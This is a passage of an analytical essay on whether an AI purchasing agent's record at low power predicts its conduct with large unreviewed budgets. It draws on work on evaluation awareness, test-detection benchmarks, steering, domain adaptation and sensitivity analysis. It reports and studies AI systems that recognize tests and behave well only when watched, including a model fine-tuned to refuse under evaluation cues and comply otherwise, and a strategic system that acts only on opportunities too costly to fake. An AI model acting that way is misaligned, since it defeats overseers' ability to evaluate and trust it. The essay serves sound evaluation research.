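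Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says the result matters but doesn't justify radical skepticism. It means that observers need some assumptions that behavior can't supply, such as that people are at least weakly rational. In the optimistic case, a few labeled examples of biases would let an algorithm interpret everything people have written about their own motives. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Mistakes can even help an observer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever its reward function is. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the reward it values more. A careful agent may likewise reveal less about its goals than a reckless one.

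If gaining power changes only the agent's environment, the sign reversal doesn't affect predictions, because both explanations predict the same behavior everywhere. The predictions differ if the agent's planning also improves. An agent that wants to save will then save more, while one that wants to waste but has been failing to will start wasting. In a more realistic case, an agent leaves unguarded money alone. It may not want the money, or it may not have worked out how to take it, and greater ability would be a reason to worry only in the second case.

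### Tests that could separate the two goals

These conditions suggest some low-power tests, none of which puts more than €500 at risk. The percentages again use λ = 0.5.

| Test | Wants to finish the task | Wants to hold resources |
|---|---|---|
| The company renews the budget whatever happens | Fills 88% of orders | Fills 50% |
| Filling the order costs the agent next month's budget | Fills 88% | Fills 12% |
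| Nobody can fill the order, and the agent may return the money or keep it | Returns it 50% of the time | Returns it 12% of the time |

The middle test is a small version of the high-power choice. The last one resembles a finding in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), which presents an algorithm that picks the environments in which to watch an expert. Given 100 random mazes, the algorithm often picked ones with no route to any goal. An expert that wanders evenly around such a maze shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. The version that selected mazes this way from the start needed 20 demonstrations to get a result that took 100 when the researchers cycled through the mazes.

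To find out whether the agent wants less oversight, the company has to let it affect oversight. It could offer the agent a choice between two queues of identical small orders, one reviewed and one not. An agent that doesn't care about oversight would choose each about half the time. To separate goals from mistakes, the company could instruct the agent to move money between accounts for a legitimate purpose, using the same steps a theft would require. If the agent can do that, lack of skill doesn't explain why it leaves unguarded money alone.

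The variety of environments matters more than the number of demonstrations. Villin and colleagues also compared methods on 1,000 new environments. After 100 demonstrations from a diverse set, the worst loss was 0.029 for rewards inferred from environments the algorithm had chosen and 0.182 for rewards inferred from a single environment. Copying the expert's behavior from a single environment gave 0.150. So when the observer has seen only one environment, inferring the goal may be no better than extrapolating the behavior.

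Their main theorem splits the error in a new environment into two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other depends on features of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no test environment reveals, so more observation in the test environments can't reduce it. One source of this error is rewards in states the agent could never reach in the tests, such as having €50 million. The tests in the table measure how much the agent wants €500. The company can extend the result to €50 million only by assuming a formula for the reward, for example that it depends on money in the same way at every scale. In the investment example, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, and could then determine it exactly. But such a formula, like the smoothness limit for violation rates, is an assumption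 that allows extrapolation, and the low-power data can't confirm it at the scale that matters.

### The goal has to stay fixed

The theorems also require the agent to pursue the same reward in every environment. Rolland and colleagues allow the observer to watch one agent while its environment changes over time, but only if its reward stays fixed. In the example, w and h must each have the same value when the company runs its tests as when it hands over the accounts.

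This is at least plausible if the company doesn't change the model's weights. After further training or a change of model, the company would have to measure w and h again. The experiments described later on how training shifts goals give reason not to assume that w and h would be the same.

Greater ability can also change what counts toward a goal, even if w and h stay the same. An agent that values "resources" may at first recognize only its budget as a resource. A more capable version may also count computing power, contacts and freedom from review. The prediction would then fail even though the tests had correctly measured the agent's interest in its budget.

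## When the system can tell a test from a real opportunity

Patients in a Los Angeles trial don't respond differently because someone hopes to use the results in New York, and the transport formulas depend on this. But an AI agent may be able to work out which setting it is in and act accordingly. In the diagram of the purchasing agent, the test would then influence the decision through perceived oversight. *Evaluation awareness* is the dependence of behavior on signals that correlate with being tested.

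Gaps in the records are harder to fill when the system can tell a test from a real opportunity. If a trial left out people over 75, researchers can recruit some. If the company has never seen its agent handle €50 million without review, it can stage such a situation. But if the agent recognizes the staging, the company only gets another observation of how the agent behaves in tests.

### A theorem about indistinguishable systems

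Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a problem of identifiability. Let h be the history of an interaction, z any cue that correlates with being tested, and d(a | h, z) the probability that the system takes action a. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Evaluators observe behavior in only a finite set of histories.
- The possible dispositions include some that respond to z.
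- At least two possible dispositions act alike in every tested history and differently elsewhere.

No test limited to those histories can then tell the two dispositions apart. The probability of any record depends on what the evaluator does, which cues the test gives, and how the system responds. All three are the same for both dispositions, so any record is as likely under one as under the other.

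The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as illustrative, not as a universal impossibility result. The practical question is whether real systems can have such dispositions.

The first of Santos-Grueiro's two examples is a simulation in which agents cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails are always present in the tests but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other avoids it only where it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.4 percent.

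The second is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned it on about 1,500 examples to output the label "refuse" when an opening notice indicated evaluation and "comply" when it indicated deployment. The model output the right label on every new prompt. Anyone who tested it only under the evaluation notice would have seen it always refuse.

The learned rule usually failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the notices. The model gave the right label in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its answers contained neither label. It had apparently learned to respond to particular wording more than to the idea of being tested.

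Neither example shows that real systems follow such conditional rules, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that good behavior implies deception or that testing is useless. Santos-Grueiro argues that we can't count on training to favor simpler, unconditional rules, because so little fine-tuning was enough to make the model switch. That seems too strong, since the training data explicitly rewarded switching. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a system that developers reward only for behaving well.

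The theorem applies whether an agent depends on cues accidentally or strategically. For example, an agent might check invoices carefully only because the test invoices share a layout it has learned to handle. In the tests, it would look the same as an agent that is careful everywhere or one that is careful only when watched.

### How far behavior can diverge

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on the difference between behavior in tests and in deployment. Suppose the two are equally common, and let I be the amount of information that the system's observations carry about which one it is in, measured in nats (a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms). The probability of any action can then differ between the two by at most

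√(2I)

Guaranteeing a difference of no more than 2 percentage points requires I ≤ 0.0002. A system that can always tell a test from a real opportunity has I = 0.69, and the limit on the difference is then above 1, so it rules out nothing. More realistic tests reduce I and leave less room for behavior to diverge.

When a system gains power, however, it can observe the power itself. An agent with €50 million can see the money in the account. If it never saw such a sum in testing, the balance alone lets it tell tests from real use perfectly, however natural the tests looked. To prevent this, evaluators would also have to imitate the larger budget convincingly.

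### What the test would have cost

Vojta and Tomáš argue in *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* (2026) that realistic tests are least affordable where they matter most. Even if a system can't tell directly whether a situation is real, it can consider how much the situation would have cost to fake and whether any evaluator would have paid that much. If none would have, the situation is probably real.

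They assume a system that is capable, has goals people would oppose, plans ahead, and knows roughly how developers test it. They claim that such a system could behave well by default and act on its own goals only when an opportunity would have been too expensive for developers to fake. They don't argue that such systems are likely.

An evaluator can ask a model in about a minute whether it would use a country's nuclear weapons to seize power, and running a published benchmark may cost a few hundred dollars. But it would be extremely expensive for an outsider to imitate the inside of a leading AI company, including its research data, unreleased models and internal messages. The invented details have to be consistent with one another and with the information the system already has. The number of pairs that could conflict rises from 4,950 for a hundred details to 499,500 for a thousand.

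Let c(x) be the cost of imitating situation x, and let B be the most that evaluators will spend. Tests therefore overlap with real situations only where c(x) is at most B. A fake €500 order is cheap, but a convincing €50 million budget requires a bank, suppliers and contracts that stay consistent for months.

Vojta and Tomáš conjecture that high-stakes situations take a lot of resources to imitate, and say that proving this would require a theory of how the resources needed for testing grow with a task's complexity. There may be exceptions, since a single administrator password could be both dangerous and easy to imitate.

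They conclude that, for this kind of system, passing every test before deployment is no evidence of what it will do afterward. But developers don't know which kind of system they have, so the tests are still informative. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a system is honest, an 8 percent chance that it would misbehave openly and fail, and a 2 percent chance that it is strategic and would pass. If it passes, the chance that it is honest rises to about 98 percent, and the chance that it is strategic rises slightly, to about 2.2 percent.

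One reader objected that a system can't know when its test was built. Evaluators in 2032 could use better tools to show it a fake 2026, generating the surroundings as needed and rewinding whenever the system noticed a contradiction. The reply was that a clever system in a complex situation would force them to rewind so often that building the environment properly might take less work. That is a guess, and AI tools may make elaborate fakes easier to build. Tests built in 2032 would also come too late if the system had already acted on a real opportunity in 2028.

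### Making tests harder to recognize

Developers could give the system less information, so that a fake opportunity needs fewer details. Vojta and Tomáš point out that the same limits would have to apply after deployment. If the purchasing agent gets internet access only after the tests end, it can infer from the access that it is no longer being tested. Important work also tends to require a lot of information, and an agent can't manage €50 million without knowing about the suppliers.

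Another proposal is to plant errors in real use, so that an error is no longer evidence of a test. Vojta and Tomáš consider this a bad idea. Developers can plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of, and they can't corrupt information that the work depends on.

They see more merit in asking for the system's help. Developers would explain why they need tests and ask the system not to examine its surroundings more than the task requires, and could then treat violations as a warning sign. But some tasks reveal too much about its surroundings anyway, so even an honest system would trigger warnings, and a company eager to deploy might ignore them.

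The most promising option, in their view, is to test on work that the evaluator really does. The company could use last year's purchases, for which it already has genuine emails and contracts. Still, a test has to be disconnected from real consequences, and this can leave clues that it is a test. For example, if researchers test an AI adviser on a grant proposal they have already submitted, it may notice that the deadline has passed.

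The company would also need to run many such tests. Suppose the tests are indistinguishable from real use, and the agent misbehaves rarely and at random. With N tests for every real use, the first misbehavior happens in a test with probability N/(N + 1). That is 91 percent with ten tests per real use, 50 percent with one test per real use, and 9 percent with one test for every ten real uses.

### The comparison with people

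*The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* proposes judging an evaluation by whether it would still work if a competent person with an agenda took the AI's place. An exam can show whether a translator knows French, because the translator has no reason to hide it. A performance review is less informative, because employees behave better when they know someone is reviewing them. To prevent theft, employers use cameras, audits and second signatures rather than a test of honesty.

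Societies likewise rely on constitutions, term limits and independent oversight to constrain politicians, rather than testing them for corruption and giving power to those who pass. The essay concludes that the evaluations people most want for AI safety are the ones that already fail for humans or that nobody attempts.

The analogy has limits, some of which the essay acknowledges. It suggests that testing candidates for certain personality traits and basic numeracy would probably help, but notes that this would be undemocratic and raise the question of who sets the test. So the lack of such tests doesn't show that they would be useless. Developers can also rerun an AI many times without it remembering, which nobody can do with a politician. But an AI may notice statistical patterns in a test that a person would miss.

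The essay recommends arrangements that have worked reasonably well with people: continued monitoring, divided powers, incident reporting, and systems designed to be easy to oversee. For the company, this could mean requiring a second signature on large orders, no matter how well the agent did in its tests.

### How well current models recognize tests

These arguments apply to current systems only if they can recognize tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They assembled 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. They chose the questions that worked best for each model from a list of 20. A record scored higher when more of the model's answers pointed to a test.

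The *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

These figures show how much behavior *could* diverge. If no cutoff on the score flags more than a share J more of the test records than of the real ones, the AUROC can't exceed

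1 − (1 − J)²/2

An AUROC of 0.89 therefore requires a J of at least 0.53. A system that behaved well only above the best cutoff would behave well at least 53 percentage points more often in tests than in real use. For an AUROC of 0.76, the gap would be at least 31 points.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell tests from real use, but not whether they act on that ability. They asked the models directly and assumed the answers were honest. Their records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic. The models were also partly detecting writing style. In one comparison, the identity of the model that had produced a real record explained 11 percent of the variation in scores.

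Researchers also check whether models raise the possibility of a test unprompted. Li and colleagues summarize results from 2025. Forkast, a news site, reports figures from Apollo Research's 2026 tests of OpenAI models, and *Claude Mythos Preview* summarizes Anthropic's own study of that model.

| Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning about being tested, in Apollo's tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs |
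| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated awareness over the course of training | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| GPT-5.5 (a test version) | Stated awareness in Apollo's tests | 43% of samples |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stated awareness in Apollo's tests | 16% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs that it was considering a test | About 29% of transcripts |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Awareness in Apollo's tests | 41.1% of samples |

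The rates come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. A low rate of stated awareness can also mislead, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Anthropic acknowledges that selecting transcripts in which a model never mentions a test is far from enough.

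Evaluators have begun to discount their own results. According to the AI publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment." Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. It explained that the model often recognized the tests, so the results might not represent its behavior in similar real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

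Tests built from real work are harder for models to recognize. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran real deployment tasks through its testing software, and models couldn't reliably distinguish them from the original data. They could still recognize the institute's invented safety scenarios to some extent. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks in simulation, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor. Such tests represent ordinary work better, but they don't cover powers that no deployed system has had.

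### Changing what the model believes

A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. It could also behave worse, as Li and colleagues point out, if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. OpenAI accordingly distinguishes *metagaming*, where a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from *oversight gaming*, where it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation.

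Researchers can test whether a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior by changing that belief while keeping the scenario the same. They identify a pattern of internal activity that accompanies recognition of a test and suppress it while the model works, a technique called *steering*. This approximates setting the model's belief to "this is not a test."

In one such experiment, apparently on Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering lowered the model's stated awareness of being tested from about 80 percent to between 0 and 40 percent. Misaligned behavior rose from 0 percent to between 1 and 9 percent, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The model may therefore have shown no misaligned behavior originally partly because it recognized the test.

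The results for Claude Mythos Preview were more mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report, suppressing test awareness and related patterns made the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The limited effects are more relevant to the question of power, and mildly reassuring. But across the six steering conditions, more awareness generally went with more misbehavior. Steering may also change more than the model's belief that it is being tested.

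In principle, the company could show its agent a simulated €50 million account and steer it to believe that the account is real. If this worked, it would provide the missing data at little risk. Carlsmith considers something similar, and compares it to inducing a convincing hallucination instead of building an elaborate stage set. But he doesn't think developers can count on fake opportunities. For some opportunities, such as those that follow a major technological advance, creating a fake may be much harder than recognizing one.

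### If the system is not trying to mislead

Carlsmith separates deception from the rest of the problem. Suppose a system reliably follows instructions in safe situations, and developers have ruled out that it is faking. It could still go wrong with more power, but it would not be hiding its problems, so developers could study milder versions of them and trust what they saw.

The company could use the method from the football fans example, but vary the agent's power instead. It could raise the limit on some orders from €500 to €1,000 and then to €5,000, predicting the agent's behavior before each step. Even after several correct predictions, predicting its behavior at €50 million would be a large extrapolation.

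Accidental dependence on cues also becomes easier to find. In the lava simulation, evaluators would have caught the second agent almost immediately if they had removed the guardrails from half of the test layouts. The same approach works for an agent that relies on the layout of invoices, but not for one that treats the missing guardrails as another possible test.

Carlsmith considers ruling out deception conceptually the hardest step in his plan. He suggests studying the ingredients of deception separately, deliberately training models to deceive under controlled conditions, and looking for cases that arise naturally. But if developers keep retraining a system until their detector stops finding deception, they may only teach the system to hide its deception better. Carlsmith thinks this risk is smaller if they use the detector to check the finished system and never train against it.

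## Which assumptions can be tested, and with what data

The company can use the agent's record to predict how it will handle €50 million only if several assumptions hold, so the company would like to check as many of them as possible before handing over the money. These assumptions are at least specific enough to be wrong, whereas safety claims about AI seldom come in a form that can be checked. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.

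The company can check the assumptions against two kinds of data. Source data are the old records plus any new tests at low power. A *target sample* is a small number of decisions that the agent makes with its new power, such as 200 orders that it places from the larger budget and that auditors investigate afterward. Either kind of data can refute an assumption. Passing a test supports an assumption only if a false assumption would probably have failed it.

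| Assumption | Can source data refute it? | Can a small target sample refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision mechanism is unchanged | No, because they all come from the old mechanism | Yes, in the situations sampled |
| The company has measured all effect modifiers | Only for modifiers that varied in the source | Yes, if the missing one noticeably changes the rates |
| Overlap | Yes, when combined with a description of the target situations | Yes, even without knowing what the agent did |
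| Behavior changes by a limited amount beyond the data | They can show that the limit is too low, but not that it is high enough | Only if the sample includes the unfamiliar situations |
| The goal is stable | Only by testing a retrained agent again at low power | Partly, because different goals can lead to the same choices |
| Grounding | Yes, if testers can compare the agent's predictions with results | Yes, for the decisions the agent takes |
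| Behavior doesn't depend on test signals | Yes, if behavior changes when testers vary the signals | Only if the agent can't tell that the sample is a check |

The company needs behavioral data to check the first assumption, that the agent's goal is stable, only if it has retrained the agent, since retraining may change the goal. It can then repeat its low-power tests, such as renewing the budget whatever the agent does, and see whether the agent still fills 88 percent of orders. A different result would refute the assumption, but the same result wouldn't prove it, because the agent could still have a goal that small orders can't reveal, such as getting rid of the accountant.

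To check grounding, the company can ask the agent to predict the result of each order before placing it. If events it gives an 80 percent chance happen only 60 percent of the time, its beliefs are wrong, at least if it acts on the probabilities it states. Testers can also instruct it to place orders it would normally avoid, which provides data on decisions missing from the records. To check whether the agent responds to test signals, they can vary cues such as the layout of the invoices. This exposes accidental dependence on those cues but not strategic dependence.

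Much of the data in the right-hand column, unlike the data in the middle one, requires the company to give the agent some of the new power and observe its behavior on a target sample. The company can safely do this only where it could recover from a violation, so the sample will leave out the situations that Carlsmith calls dangerous inputs.

### What a causal diagram implies about the data

Data can reveal some errors in a causal diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that a causal model yields testable implications as well as answers to causal questions. Typically, an implication is that two variables are independent once a third is fixed. A rule called *d-separation* finds these implications by checking whether the fixed variables block every path between the other two. In the chain Z → X → Y, fixing X blocks the path, so Z and Y should then be independent.

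Suppose that in the company's diagram, order size affects the decision only through the perceived chance of getting away with a violation. Small and large orders with the same perceived chance should then have equal violation rates. If auditors compare such orders and find 5 violations in 1,000 orders of about €50 and 20 in 1,000 orders of about €500, the diagram is probably wrong, and order size affects the decision directly. The company can run this test without granting any new power.

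Selection nodes have similar implications if we treat the setting as one more variable, S. When S has no arrow into the decision and no hidden factor interferes, the agent should act the same way in the same situation in both settings. The source records can't be used to test this because S never varies in them. A company that leaves more arrows out of its diagram can transport more findings, but it also has more predictions to check.

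Several diagrams can pass all the same tests, as the Los Angeles example with language skill showed. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) stress in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that more observations of the same kind can't resolve such an ambiguity. Their examples include counts of disease cases, which depend on both how many people are infected and how many infections doctors detect. The agent's record is ambiguous in the same way. If auditors record violations in 0.1 percent of orders, the true rate could be 0.1 percent if they detect every violation, or 10 percent if they detect one in a hundred. The company needs a different kind of evidence, which it could get, for example, by planting fake violations and counting how many the auditors find.

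### Why an unchanged rule guarantees so little

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called *domain adaptation*. A learner has labeled examples (situations with their correct answers) from a source and unlabeled examples (situations alone) from a target, and has to predict the missing labels. The company is in this position when it knows how the agent handled small orders and can list the large orders it plans to allow, but doesn't know how the agent will handle them.

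Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions:

- **Unchanged rule.** The label depends on the situation in the same way in both settings. This is covariate shift, the assumption that holds when the agent's weights stay fixed.
- **Similar situations.** The two settings contain similar mixes of situations.
- **Shared predictor.** A single predictor from some simple family makes few errors in both settings.

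Earlier work showed that similar situations and a shared predictor are together enough for learning to succeed. Ben-David and colleagues prove that an unchanged rule can't replace either condition.

One of their examples can be adapted to purchasing. Source orders have odd amounts from €1 to €499, and target orders have even amounts from €2 to €500. The agent is honest when the amount is odd and pads the order when it is even. Its rule is the same in both settings, and the shares of source and target orders in any range of amounts differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. Yet the agent is honest on every source order and pads every target order. Real agents are unlikely to base their honesty on whether an amount is odd, but the assumption of an unchanged rule doesn't exclude such behavior.

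The proof uses two possible agents that act alike on all source orders and oppositely on all target orders. Both give the learner the same data, so the learner makes the same predictions for both. Each prediction about a target order is right for one agent and wrong for the other. The two error rates therefore add up to 100 percent, so at least one is 50 percent or more. Neither a better algorithm nor a larger sample can avoid this unless someone observes how the agent behaves in the target.

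Overlap in the strict mathematical sense doesn't solve the problem. If one source order in a million has an even amount, overlap holds, but a sample of 10,000 orders has a 99 percent chance of containing no even amounts. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible situations grows. This is a problem for language-model agents because their situation includes everything they have read during the task, which makes the number of possible situations very large.

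Reweighting the source data to resemble the target, the standard remedy in earlier sections, can also make predictions worse. Suppose source orders are spread evenly over perceived chances from 0 to 100 percent, and the agent breaks the rules only between 70 and 90. The company uses a predictor with one cutoff that predicts honesty below it and violations above it. The best cutoff for the source is 70, which gives wrong predictions only for the tenth of orders above 90.

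All target orders lie above 90. After reweighting, only source orders in that range count, and the agent handled those honestly, so the new predictor outputs "honest" for every order. If the agent is also honest above 90 in the target, reweighting replaces a predictor that is always wrong there with one that is always right, and if the agent breaks the rules there, it does the reverse. The company's data are the same in both cases. In the second case, the rule linking orders to behavior changes between source and target, but Ben-David and colleagues get the same ambiguity with an unchanged rule by interleaving source and target situations, as with the odd and even amounts.

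The positive result they build on limits the damage as follows:

|target error − source error| ≤ λ + d

Here d measures how different the two mixes of situations are, and λ is the smallest combined error that any one predictor in the family achieves across both settings. The company can estimate d from descriptions of the orders alone, but it can't estimate λ without seeing how the agent behaves in the target setting. If orders are described by their size and whether anyone reviews them, d is close to its maximum after the agent gains power, so the formula places no limit on the error.

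### Methods that can refuse to predict

Some learning methods make no prediction where the source data give no basis for one. They use labeled source examples and unlabeled target examples. In their simplest form, they assume that the same unknown rule, from a known family of rules, applies in both settings.

In *PQ learning*, where P and Q stand for the source and target distributions, a predictor may abstain on individual cases, but it must answer nearly all source cases and rarely give a wrong answer in the target. *Testable learning with distribution shift* accepts or rejects the target sample as a whole. If the method accepts, its predictor must have a low error rate in the target. The method must also usually accept when the target has the same mix of situations as the source, so it can't meet the standard by always rejecting.

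Suppose the company assumes that its agent breaks the rules whenever the perceived chance of getting away with it exceeds some unknown cutoff. The records contain no violations at chances up to 60 percent, and no orders above that. Every cutoff of 60 percent or higher fits these records, and all of them predict honesty up to 60 percent but give different predictions above it. If 30 percent of the planned orders lie above 60 percent, a PQ method could abstain on those orders and predict honesty for the rest. A testable-learning method should reject the sample.

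These methods are safe to use because they need only descriptions of the planned orders. With them, the company can identify which powers its evidence doesn't cover, where a standard predictor would extrapolate without warning. But their guarantees depend on the family of rules. If the family includes agents that behave well only when they see signs of a test, the rules that fit the records give conflicting predictions for every real order, and a PQ method would have to abstain on all of them. Excluding such agents from the family restores the predictions, but only by assuming that the system isn't one of them.

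### How many clean trials it takes

Now suppose the company takes a target sample and all n orders turn out clean. If the true violation rate is p and the orders are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 orders with no violations, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 1 percent. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million orders with no violations. For n orders, the bound is about 3/n with no violations and about 4.7/n with one.

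As with the agent's original record, the bound covers only further orders from the same mix. Suppose a sample of 200 clean orders includes five in which the agent was almost certain that nobody could detect or undo a violation. The bound is 1.5 percent for the whole mix but 45 percent for orders like those five. The orders may also not be independent. If the agent is waiting for one especially good opportunity, hundreds of earlier orders provide little evidence about what it will do when that opportunity comes.

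Certifying an imperfect system takes many more trials. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many cases are needed to certify with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 10 percent. If the true rate is 5 percent, 179 cases give an 80 percent chance of obtaining the certificate. Separate certificates for fifty kinds of case require 450 cases of each kind. If the true rate is 9 percent, just under the limit, the requirement rises to 13,407 of each kind. A company that wants separate guarantees for cloud computing, office supplies and long contracts could therefore have enough orders for a single overall guarantee but too few of each type.

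### Checking predictions against a target sample

A target sample can also test a prediction that the company has already made. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes such a check for chatbots. Developers often use a language model to judge answers because expert assessments cost much more. Landesberg and Narayan fit a formula f that estimates the expensive assessment Y from the model's score S and features X, such as answer length. Before applying the formula to another chatbot, they collect a few expensive assessments of that chatbot's answers and test whether the average *residual*, Y − f(S, X), is zero.

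They tried this on 4,961 prompts, using a strong language model for the expensive assessments. The formula passed for a clone of the original chatbot, a premium model and a version with different instructions. It failed for a chatbot designed to be unhelpful, which it greatly overrated (the average residual was −0.31). Their rule after a failure is to refit the formula or not report an absolute score.

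The company could do the same with violations. Suppose it predicts a rate of 3.7 percent in the target and auditors find 16 violations in 200 orders, or 8 percent. The average residual is 4.3 percentage points, more than three standard errors from zero, so at least one assumption behind the prediction is wrong. The test doesn't identify which one, and it can miss errors that cancel. If the prediction is 3 points too high for 90 percent of orders and 27 points too low for the rest, the average residual is zero, although the company has badly underestimated the violation rate for the most dangerous orders.

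Landesberg and Narayan also found that a standard check for overlap can mislead. When analysts reweight old records to resemble a new system's behavior, they often calculate the *effective sample size*, which falls when a few records dominate the average. In this case it was above 80 percent of the actual sample after some adjustment, yet the reweighted estimates ranked the better of two chatbots higher only 47 percent of the time, no better than guessing. For chatbots that differed meaningfully from the original, only 19 to 49 percent of the old records fell in the region that contained 90 percent of the new chatbot's answers. The effective sample size was high because the weights were spread evenly, even though most of the records were unlike the new chatbot's typical answers. The company should therefore check directly how many old orders resemble the ones it plans to allow.

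A sample taken at the start can't detect later changes, so the company would need to keep monitoring. Priye and colleagues tested monitoring on systems that classify requests to a virtual assistant and answer only when they are confident enough. When they simulated a change in the mix of requests by raising the share outside the system's scope to 30 percent, the accuracy of its answers fell to 75.3 percent. Reweighting with the true proportions restored accuracy to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of requests.

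They also simulated a change in the rule, which is closer to the company's worry. They left the requests unchanged but turned some of the system's confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting can't correct this, because the requests look the same as before. When the change affected 2.5 percent of these answers, monitoring detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3 percent of the time. The monitor had the correct answer for one request in twenty, so it would pick up roughly one extra error per 800 requests. When the change affected 10 percent, even recalibrating on new labeled data never produced a system that met the standard.

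### How wrong an assumption would have to be

When no available data can refute an assumption, researchers can still use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how wrong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Khan and colleagues do this by varying the smoothness limit L, and Huang does it for the cash grants in Uganda.

Suppose the company will go ahead if it expects violations in fewer than 5 percent of orders, and its prediction is 3.7 percent. The prediction assumes that the company has measured every effect modifier. It may have left one out, such as the agent's belief that no one would miss the money. Let δ be the number of percentage points by which this factor raises the violation rate, and let q be the share of target orders where the factor is present minus the share among otherwise similar source orders. The prediction is then too low by δ · q, and the expected rate is no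 longer below 5 percent once this reaches 1.3 points.

| How much more common the factor is in the target (q) | Effect that overturns the conclusion (δ) |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 13 points |
| 50 percentage points | 2.6 points |
| 100 percentage points | 1.3 points |

The company can judge whether such an effect is plausible by comparing it with one it has already seen. In the worked example, moving from a medium to a high chance of getting away with a violation raised the rate by 4 points. An unmeasured factor a third as strong would overturn the conclusion if it were absent from the source and present in every target order. A gain in power could easily introduce such a factor.

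Missing variables can also distort the effects of variables that the company did measure. Mukundan and colleagues give the standard formula. If the outcome depends on X₁ with coefficient β₁ and on X₂ with coefficient β₂, an analysis that leaves out X₂ will estimate

β₁ + β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂)/Var(X₁)

When X₁ is a yes-or-no variable, the fraction is the difference in average X₂ between the two groups. Suppose loose checking raises violations by 4 points, and a tempting order also raises them by 4 points. The accountant checks tempting orders more closely, so they make up 60 percent of closely checked orders and 10 percent of loosely checked ones. In the records, loose checking will then appear to raise violations by only 4 + 4 × (0.1 − 0.6) = 2 points, half the true effect.

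The same method applies to dependence on test signals. Suppose there is a small chance s that the agent behaves well only in tests and would commit a violation in every real order. The expected violation rate is then 3.7 · (1 − s) + 100 · s percent, which exceeds 5 percent once s is above about 1.4 percent. In the earlier example, an agent that had passed its tests still had a 2.2 percent chance of being strategic, enough to reverse the decision. Sensitivity analysis can't establish the true value of s, but it shows that the company would have to justify a value below about 1.4 percent.

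### Looking inside the system

*Interpretability* research studies the computations inside a model, so it might test the decision mechanism more directly than behavioral tests can. Even with unchanged weights, an agent may use different parts of its network for different inputs. The company would like to know whether the same mechanism makes the agent honest when it handles small orders and when it handles a large, unreviewed one.

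Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, ran a test of this general kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They traced the drop to an internal feature associated with refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing that feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. Researchers could similarly look for a feature that keeps the purchasing agent from padding small orders, then check in a simulation whether suppressing it has the same effect on large ones. A different effect would be evidence against a shared mechanism for small and large orders.

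The type of experiment determines what researchers can conclude. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three levels of claim, using refusal as their example. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can show that the activity predicts refusal. Changing the activity can show that it affects refusal on the prompts tested. Showing what would have happened on a particular prompt had the activity been different requires further assumptions. They treat whether any of these findings carries over to new conditions as a problem of transportability. A probe that the company fits at low power therefore needs its own selection diagram.

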